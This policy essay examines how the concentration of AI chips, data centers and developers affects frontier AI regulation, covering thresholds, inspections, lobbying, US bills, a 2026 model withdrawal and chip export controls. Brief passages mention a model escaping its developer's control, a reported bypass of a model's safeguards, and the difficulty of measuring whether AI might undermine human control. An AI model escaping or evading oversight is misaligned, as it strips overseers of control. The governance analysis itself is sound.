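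The two thresholds cover very different groups of developers. By the estimate above, 10²⁵ operations take about 3,800 H100s for 90 days, which many companies could afford. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield counted three or four models above the EU threshold in 2024, and by mid-2025 there were more than 30, according to Epoch AI. California's threshold is ten times higher. The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, which under the same assumptions would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, just below California's threshold.

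There seems to be no official list of the companies above 10²⁶. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies SB 53 should cover as a question California still has to settle. Any count will go out of date quickly. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year even if the market doesn't change.

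New York's RAISE Act adds a revenue threshold, applying its main requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All five frontier developers, or their parent companies, earn more than that, so the threshold excludes none of them. It exempts smaller companies that train a large model. It also exempts a startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet, which is a weakness if the aim is to prevent accidents with powerful models.

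The revenue test would cover no companies if the industry split into small enough ones. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October 2026. If fifty companies shared that equally, each would have about $1.6 billion and the test would cover them all. With five thousand companies, each would have about $16 million and the test would cover none.

Both kinds of threshold depend on the number of developers, which could be large or small however many operators there are. Five cloud companies, for example, could rent to five thousand developers. If all five thousand were above the threshold, a regulator could still receive their reports but could not study most of their models. The problem would then be the regulator's capacity (a later section covers what enforcement costs), and changing who owns the chips would not fix it.

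The model lever depends on operators mainly because regulators can use them to check what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the UK has an independent technical means of verifying training compute. A developer could leave out a training run, or report a model as small because it learned from the outputs of a larger one. When seven companies own nearly all frontier compute, a regulator with the legal power to question them could ask who used 38,000 chips for three months. With thousands of owners, that would be much harder, and the regulator would have to rely more on the developers' word.

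### What an operation count assumes about the chip

A limit on a chip's specifications, such as its speed, applies to one piece of hardware and needs revision when vendors change their designs. A limit on total operations is less tied to any particular chip, because the same training run takes roughly the same number of operations on an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or some other ASIC, even if a faster chip finishes it sooner.

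A developer can estimate the total without knowing anything about the chips. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and below California's. A regulator can compare this with an estimate from the hardware: the number of chips times their speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved.

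The count depends somewhat on hardware. Chips can perform more operations per second when they use numbers with fewer bits, and an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one even though it is less precise. Sastry and colleagues prefer to count all "operations", since a count of *floating-point* operations leaves out training that uses integers. California's threshold covers both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's mentions only floating-point ones.

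The problem is bigger if the chip doesn't do digital arithmetic. An analog optical chip can multiply a whole matrix by passing light through it, with no separate multiplications to count. But if developers used it to train the same sort of model, the formula would still give the number of operations a digital chip would have needed, and a regulator could write the threshold in those terms. That method would not work for neuromorphic chips, because parameters and tokens don't determine how much they compute. The threshold would need a new measure, however many operators or developers there were, but a revenue test would not need to change.

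### Laws in force and bills in Congress

The EU now has the strictest powers over models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, from August 2, the European Commission could evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Three US states have frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's published plan for managing severe risks) and incident reports. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Singer and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify": companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence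 about them, and government bodies check that evidence.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

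The FRONTIER Act came first. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it. It grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which, according to ArcaMax, put its heaviest requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That draft would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would register developers, license private organizations to audit them and receive incident reports, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). One sponsor, Rep. Scott Franklin, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced AI, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin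 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced its outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or how much of any input, including compute, goes into developing a model. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

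The bills differ in how well they would work with more developers. Placing government teams inside companies is practical with five developers, might be with fifty, and would not be with five thousand. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent auditors, whose numbers could grow with the number of developers, much as accounting firms have multiplied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It adds that a requirement for government testing before release is effective only if the agency can keep up with every new frontier model.

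This is good evidence that some versions of the model lever depend on having few developers, but none of it concerns who owns the data centers. Premise 2 is therefore weakest for the model lever. If there were fifty operators instead of five, developers' reports would be harder to check, but the legal requirements would still apply to the same companies.

### How much each lever depends on owners, sites and hardware

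In the table, "high" means the lever would lose most of its effect without the condition, "medium" means it would lose a substantial part, and "low" means it would lose little. The ratings are judgments based on the arguments above, since no government has tried the levers in a market with thousands of operators.

| Lever | Few owners | Large sites | Hardware type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility: registration and inspection | Medium; large sites can compensate | Medium; few owners can compensate | Low; owners can report any chip |
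| Facility: finding unreported sites | Low | High | Medium; relies on high power use |
| Cloud: records and checks at one provider | Low, but the provider must be independent of the developer | Low | Medium; new chips change the patterns that identify training |
| Cloud: detecting work split among providers | High | Medium; small sites force even honest developers to split runs | Low |
| Model: training threshold | Low for legal reach, medium for checking reports; also needs few developers | Low | Medium; assumes operations that can be counted |
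| Model: revenue threshold | Low; needs developers with high revenue | Low | Low |

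## Why a few large companies are easier to regulate, and when they are not

Regulators could use most of these levers on hundreds of companies if they had enough inspectors. Premise 2, that the levers work mainly because few companies operate frontier compute, is therefore partly a claim about staffing, since an agency of ordinary size can oversee a few companies. It is less certain that the agency will do so, because a small group of companies can also organize more easily against regulation.

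### What one more company costs

Some oversight costs arise once per company, however big it is. The agency needs people who know the company's systems, read its reports and deal with its lawyers. Other costs, such as counting chips, grow with the amount of compute. As a rough model,

annual cost = F × n + v × C,

where n is the number of companies, F the fixed cost of overseeing each one, C the total compute and v the cost of checking one unit of it. Dividing the same compute among more companies raises only the first term. If F were $5 million (an invented figure), that term would be $25 million for five companies and $2.5 billion for five hundred.

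An agency can skip the smallest companies, so the useful number is how many it must regulate to cover, say, 80 percent of the activity. If all companies were the same size, it would need four in a market of five and 400 in a market of 500. But the seven largest owners of AI compute have about 78 percent of it. An eighth with 120,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Tesla reported for training, would add only 0.6 percentage points. The agency would need between eight and eleven companies, depending on how big the next few are. Spending $5 million on regulating Google would cover a quarter of the world's compute, but the same amount spent on a company of Tesla's size would cover less than 1 percent.

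Leaving out a fifth of the compute is a limited problem while each of its owners is too small to train a frontier model alone. The problem grows if several of them rent to the same customer.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that because few firms develop frontier systems, regulators can keep track of their work without a huge increase in government capacity. Ball would apply the rules to companies rather than to individual models, because models change almost weekly and some are never released.

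### Five operators and five hundred

Inspections deter a company only if breaking the rule looks like a bad bet. In the standard economic account, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a company that cares only about money obeys when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose an agency has $50 million a year and each inspection costs $1 million, so it can do fifty. If an operator is hiding a violation, each inspection has a 30 percent chance of finding it. With five operators, the agency can inspect each one ten times, so its chance of finding the violation is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. With five hundred operators, it can inspect only one in ten, and the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent.

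| | 5 operators | 500 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per operator per year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance of detection | 97% | 3% |
| Fine needed to deter a gain worth 1% of revenue | just over 1% of revenue | 33% of revenue |
| Largest gain that a fine of 3% of revenue deters | 2.9% of revenue | 0.09% of revenue |

The last row uses the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue. An agency can't fully make up for rare inspections by raising fines, because a fine of a third of annual revenue would bankrupt many companies, and raising a fine beyond what a company can pay doesn't add any deterrence.

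The example overstates the advantage of having five operators because it treats the ten inspections as independent. If inspectors miss the violation because their method can't detect it, nine more visits won't help, and the chance of detection stays at 30 percent. That is still ten times the chance with five hundred operators.

A bigger problem is that the example assumes an inspection costs the same at a company with 4 million chips as at one with 40,000. Suppose inspectors have to check the hardware itself, and $1 million pays for checking 40,000 chips. Ten inspections then cover a tenth of a large operator's chips, and the chance of finding a violation hidden somewhere among them falls to 3 percent, the same as with five hundred operators. So having few companies saves money only where inspectors can learn something from things each company has only one of, such as its accounts, head office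 or compliance department.

### Gatekeepers

An agency can also make other companies do some of the monitoring. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is the classic legal analysis of this strategy. A gatekeeper is a private party who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve a company's books. Kraakman argues that the law should hold gatekeepers liable only if the misconduct is serious and hard to deter by punishing the wrongdoer directly, and gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to stop it. Gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more lenient one.

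Cloud companies meet some of these conditions quite well. Punishing developers directly is a weak deterrent, because a developer could cause more damage than it could ever pay for. Cloud companies can easily spot large training runs in their billing records. They also have little reason to turn away a big customer. SpaceX, for example, stands to collect $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic.

The number of gatekeepers matters for the condition about shopping around, because a developer is more likely to find a careless one among five hundred than among five. Heim and colleagues worry that developers could also move their work to countries with weaker oversight, so the scheme depends on many governments adopting it.

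But a government can also have too few gatekeepers to punish any of them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five big accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors indicted it over its work for Enron. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, the Justice Department agreed to a $456 million settlement and deferred prosecution. Many observers thought it feared that a conviction would leave only three big auditors. A government that wanted to shut down one of five hyperscalers would face the same difficulty, because the customers would include hospitals, banks and its own agencies.

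### What a carbon tax can do with a few thousand taxpayers

In climate policy, too, regulating a small number of companies is easier than regulating every source of emissions. Americans burn fossil fuel in hundreds of millions of cars, furnaces and boilers, and no agency could measure the emissions from each one. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009), Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach propose collecting the tax "upstream", where the fuel enters the economy, from businesses such as coal mines, oil refineries and natural gas processors. They estimate that taxing a few thousand taxpayers would cover about 80 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions, and that covering almost 90 percent would cost only modestly more.

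This supports regulating where companies are few, but a few thousand is still a lot. The tax could work with so many because overseeing each taxpayer is simple. An official checks how much fuel was sold and multiplies by the tax rate. At $20,000 each, overseeing 3,000 companies would cost $60 million a year. At the $5 million each assumed above for AI companies, it would cost $15 billion. A register of data centers is more like the carbon tax, and could probably cover thousands of companies. Reviewing whether a developer has handled a dangerous model properly takes expert judgment, so the number of companies matters much more.

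Regulators can learn less from counting chips than from measuring coal upstream. A ton of coal contains a known amount of carbon, which will end up in the air almost regardless of who burns it. A chip can run a weather forecast or help design a weapon, and its owner's inventory doesn't show which. Gaps in coverage can also matter more for AI. A carbon tax that misses a fifth of emissions still covers the rest, but a safety rule that misses one developer may miss the only dangerous one.

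### Why small groups are good at lobbying

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why companies can also lobby more easily when there are few of them. If lobbying weakens a rule, every company in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing, so each would like the others to pay. A company will pay for the whole campaign only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost, which is more likely when the industry has few companies.

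Suppose a weaker rule would save the industry $1 billion, and lobbying for it would cost $50 million. With five equal companies, each would gain $200 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. With five hundred, each would gain $2 million, and at least 26 would have to split the cost for each to come out ahead. Members of the public would have even less incentive to organize. If the weaker rule cost Americans $1 billion in total, each would lose about $3, which is too little for most people to spend time opposing it.

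George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek out regulation and then get it run mainly for their benefit. One thing they want from government is control over who may enter the business. Companies also pay a fixed cost to comply with regulation. Spending $10 million a year on audits and reports would hardly matter to Anthropic but would stop many startups. Strict rules could therefore help keep the number of companies small, and both the agency and the existing companies might come to prefer that.

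Fragmented industries can also capture their regulators. Some of Stigler's main examples are licensed occupations, which have thousands of members and still got rules that kept competitors out. Olson's explanation is that large groups can organize if they offer members something outsiders don't get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Breaking up an industry therefore makes lobbying harder but doesn't end it.

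Companies can also influence a government without lobbying if it depends on them. The US government wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and it buys their products. Governments and AI companies also hire from the same small pool of experts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a senior role to Matt Clifford, the chair of the British research funding agency ARIA and a former AI adviser to the prime minister. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called holding both roles a clear conflict of interest in a letter (House of Commons, 2026). The science minister said officials had agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026), but Clifford resigned from ARIA four days after the announcement. ARIA funds research and does not regulate, so this was not regulatory capture, but a regulator that needed people who understood frontier AI would recruit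 from much the same group.

Finally, the agency may know only what the companies choose to disclose. Having more companies would help a little, because the agency could compare their reports. If one company out of 500 reports a tenth of the accident rate that the others do, the agency should inspect it. With only five companies that all work differently, an unusual figure may not indicate a problem.

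### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so by the next day it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

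In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it was probably an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company immediately, without the public comment period that a normal regulation needs.

One letter to one company took two of the world's most powerful models off the market in about a day, which is the kind of speed we would expect from the enforcement argument. Other developers noticed. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic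 was an implicit threat to every other frontier developer. If so, the government's action against one company did a good deal to deter the others.

But the order applied to a developer, not an operator, and Commerce did not need any data center to act. The order worked partly because users reached the models through Anthropic's own service. If Anthropic had published the models for anyone to download, Commerce could not have recalled the copies. Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud provider, came closest to being a gatekeeper. It reportedly showed the government a way around Fable's safeguards, which it would have found by testing the model, not by looking at cloud records.

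Whether the order was justified is still disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and that the few vulnerabilities it exposed were minor, were already known to the government, and could be found by other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

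Just Security pointed out that it is also unclear why the government acted only against Anthropic. The two were already in a dispute. In February Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk, a designation that, according to R Street, no American company had received before. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but it does show a danger of having few companies, one that Olson and Stigler say little about. A government can deal with five developers individually, by sending each a letter with its own terms, but to deal with five hundred it would need a general rule and would have to give reasons that applied to all of them.

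The administration backed down quickly. On June 26 it let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Rozenshtein had expected the government to want a quick end to the dispute, because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. If that is why it backed down, the government depends on the industry in the way critics worry about. But the Commerce Secretary's letter of June 26, which Tech Policy Press quoted, said the reason was that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

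Outsiders also cannot check how the government now makes such decisions. It reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models in August and has kept it secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers.

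### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months after the withdrawal, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it reflected proposals the company had been promoting since June.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine developers and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

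Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to its judgment and would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The draft would also override state frontier AI laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim praised its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

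Anthropic looks a lot like Olson's company that is big enough to pay for the campaign alone. It could afford to write a whole federal bill and present it to members of Congress, which few startups or citizens' groups could do. The bill's exemptions and hurdles would help every frontier developer, including those that hadn't paid for the drafting.

Still, the draft shows an attempt at influence, not success. After it leaked, safety advocates attacked it, and Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Lawmakers have moved away from Anthropic's position, at least on this point. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have overridden state frontier laws, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

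The requirement for a court order would make a dangerous model harder to stop, but it would also have protected Anthropic from an order like the one in June. Days before that order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models but that companies needed protection against political favoritism. The Center for American Progress, which does not sell models, also wants judicial review of any restriction. A company can have a selfish reason for supporting a provision that is partly right, so it is better to judge the provision by its details. For example, requiring the court to weigh the harm to the public from *not* blocking a model would offer the same protection with less risk that a dangerous model stays in use.

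### The evidence METR could not publish

From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered.

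Even so, the arrangement produced information that Anthropic's own disclosures had not. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a best estimate of just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a finding that an evaluator captured by the company would have been unlikely to publish.

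However, neither readers nor legislators can check METR's work. On November 27, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 but acknowledged that the redactions make it hard for others to verify the findings. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence by December 11.

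METR's problem was that it had no legal right to the evidence. It worked by invitation, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. The small number of developers is not to blame, since a company with five hundred rivals would have just as much reason to keep its methods secret, and a monopoly would have less. A regulator with the power to demand documents would be in a stronger position, and could use that power over five companies far more easily than over five hundred.

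Seeing the documents might not be enough either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. METR's own staff disagreed about the speedup, and said that neither 1.3 nor three times the old rate would have surprised them. When experts are this unsure, a company can more easily argue for the interpretation it prefers, and outsiders need the evidence to judge whether it is right.

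### Reach and speed against independence

The two sides of the argument fit into one condition if the deterrence formula includes the government's willingness to act:

chance of detection × chance that the government acts × penalty > gain.

In the earlier example, the detection rate was 97 percent with five operators and 3 percent with five hundred. The agency would do better with five unless the government was about 32 times less willing to punish a large operator than a small one. If repeated inspections share the same blind spot, a tenfold difference in willingness would cancel the advantage. If inspectors must check the chips one by one, any greater reluctance to punish large operators would make five operators harder to regulate than five hundred.

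With these numbers, splitting the industry into fifty companies would be a poor compromise, because the agency would lose much of the benefit of having few companies while the companies could still organize to lobby. Each company would get one inspection a year, so detection would drop from 97 to 30 percent. Lobbying would become only slightly harder, since three companies could share the $50 million cost and still come out ahead.

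Having only a few companies to regulate helps most when a government already knows what it wants done and needs to reach all of them quickly, for instance to register clusters or stop the release of a model. It helps less when the government must first find out whether something is dangerous, because it then depends on evidence and expertise that the companies hold. Published criteria, court review and a legal right to the evidence would all make a regulator more independent without requiring more companies.

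Independent operators could also help provide evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but the public can't verify this. A regulator could check it against Amazon's and Google's billing records, although those wouldn't show how much of the research was done by AI.

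## Controlling those who sell chips and controlling those who run them

The US government has relied more on the chip-supply lever, which premise 2 leaves out, than on any other.

### Where a government can step in

Four stages of chip production are concentrated enough to be chokepoints. The table below gives Akimitsu's shares for design, lithography with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix leads in memory, and Samsung and Micron supply the rest. The fourth stage is fabrication. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, nearly all of it TSMC's. Samsung and Intel have expanded since, but TSMC still makes most advanced AI chips.

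Nvidia's share must be lower when measured in computing power. The hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia compute but 71 percent of all AI compute, which is possible only if chips from other designers, mainly Google and Amazon, provide at least a quarter of the total.

| Stage and largest companies | What a government can do | When | Whom it reaches | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
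| Lithography: ASML, 100% of EUV machines | Deny or license machines; stop repairs | Years before a chip exists | Every factory that needs the machines | Which chips the factory makes |
| Memory: SK Hynix, about 57% | Deny or license sales | Before final assembly | Designers whose chips need fast memory | Which data center gets the chip |
| Fabrication: TSMC, most advanced AI chips | License orders; demand reports on designers | Before the chip ships | Every designer without its own factory | Final performance, if another company does the packaging |
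| Design: Nvidia, 86% | Deny or license sales; require tracking | At sale, and later through software or future orders | Buyers worldwide | Who has the chip after a resale; what it computes |
| Operation: five hyperscalers, 71% of compute | Inspect sites; license large customers; order a cutoff | While the chips run | Customers and in-house labs | Customers' code and data; compute at other companies |

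Only one of the four leading suppliers, Nvidia, is American. The US government applies its export law to the others through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. The rule is broad because advanced AI chips are hard to make without American tools and software. The US government still benefits from the support of the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments.

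### Why the chip rules keep changing

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The first rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and so needed no license. A year later the government restricted these too, after learning that some uncontrolled chips could train models almost as well as controlled ones.

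The 2023 rule dropped the limit on link speed and relied on "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but more memory bandwidth than the H100, which makes it good at inference. The government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025.

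Under the current policy for China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, the government reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what the vendor has shipped to American customers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has nevertheless stopped selling H200s under these licenses.

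Rules of this kind need frequent revision because designers know the limit and can change a chip to get under it while keeping most of what customers want.

The government can partly avoid this problem by regulating the factory. A designer can lie about a chip's performance, and the factory may be unable to tell from the design file, but it knows which production process it is using. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process needs a license, unless the designer is trusted or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has few enough transistors. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

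Lying designers were a real concern. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. Another Chinese designer, Sophgo, had reportedly ordered it. (Sophgo denied any business with Huawei.)

The factory rule also requires factories to report on their less established customers, because a few factories deal with a much larger number of designers and packagers. Regulators find a small number of operators attractive for the same reason.

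### Smuggling

Nvidia is a chokepoint only for the first sale. After that, its chips pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, which are far too numerous to watch closely.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a smuggling pattern in which a front company legally buys the hardware from an American supplier, the paperwork names a buyer that never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. One of the alleged front companies, in Tampa, presented itself as a real estate business. In another case, prosecutors accuse a Californian of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

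Inspections can fail to detect diverted servers. Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, counted 2,107 servers at a customer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a broker and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. The broker has pleaded guilty, and a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia in the case.

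Suppliers' employees may also take part in chip smuggling. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China.

These cases probably cover a small part of the smuggling. Faisal's four cases, including the one involving Super Micro, total $974 million, which would buy about 32,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents during 2024 and 2025, so these cases would account for between 2 and 11 percent.

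The controls still limit what Chinese companies can get. Even the high estimate of 1.6 million is less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and many Chinese buyers would have had to share it.

### Tracking chips after the sale

Congress may soon require exporters to keep track of their chips. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would choose a method, such as site inspections, statements from the companies, or signals from the chip itself. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would put the requirement into effect within a year of becoming law. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. The alleged sticker-swapping before the Commerce inspection suggests this is a good objection.

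The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though he has nothing in writing.

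On December 3, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal writes that two other bills would be attached with it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. None of the three was law as of December 4.

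Nvidia has started tracking chips without waiting for Congress. On November 30 it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It will also send inspectors (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, a small fraction of those in use, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

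EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location partly from how long its messages take. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 500 kilometers and can't be in China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country. The check would also expose a dummy server, which can't respond.

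Location doesn't show who is using a chip, though. A Chinese company can rent chips that never leave Malaysia, and the tracking software would report nothing wrong.

A government would need a meter on the chip itself to see what the chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each of which stops working when its authorized allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But no working prototype exists, and the paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and wide deployment another 4 years. If vendors began now, such meters would become common between 2032 and 2034.

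### An export rule that regulates operators

For now, the easiest way to find out who is using a chip is to ask the operator. The November 2026 export rule uses this method for data centers abroad that serve companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

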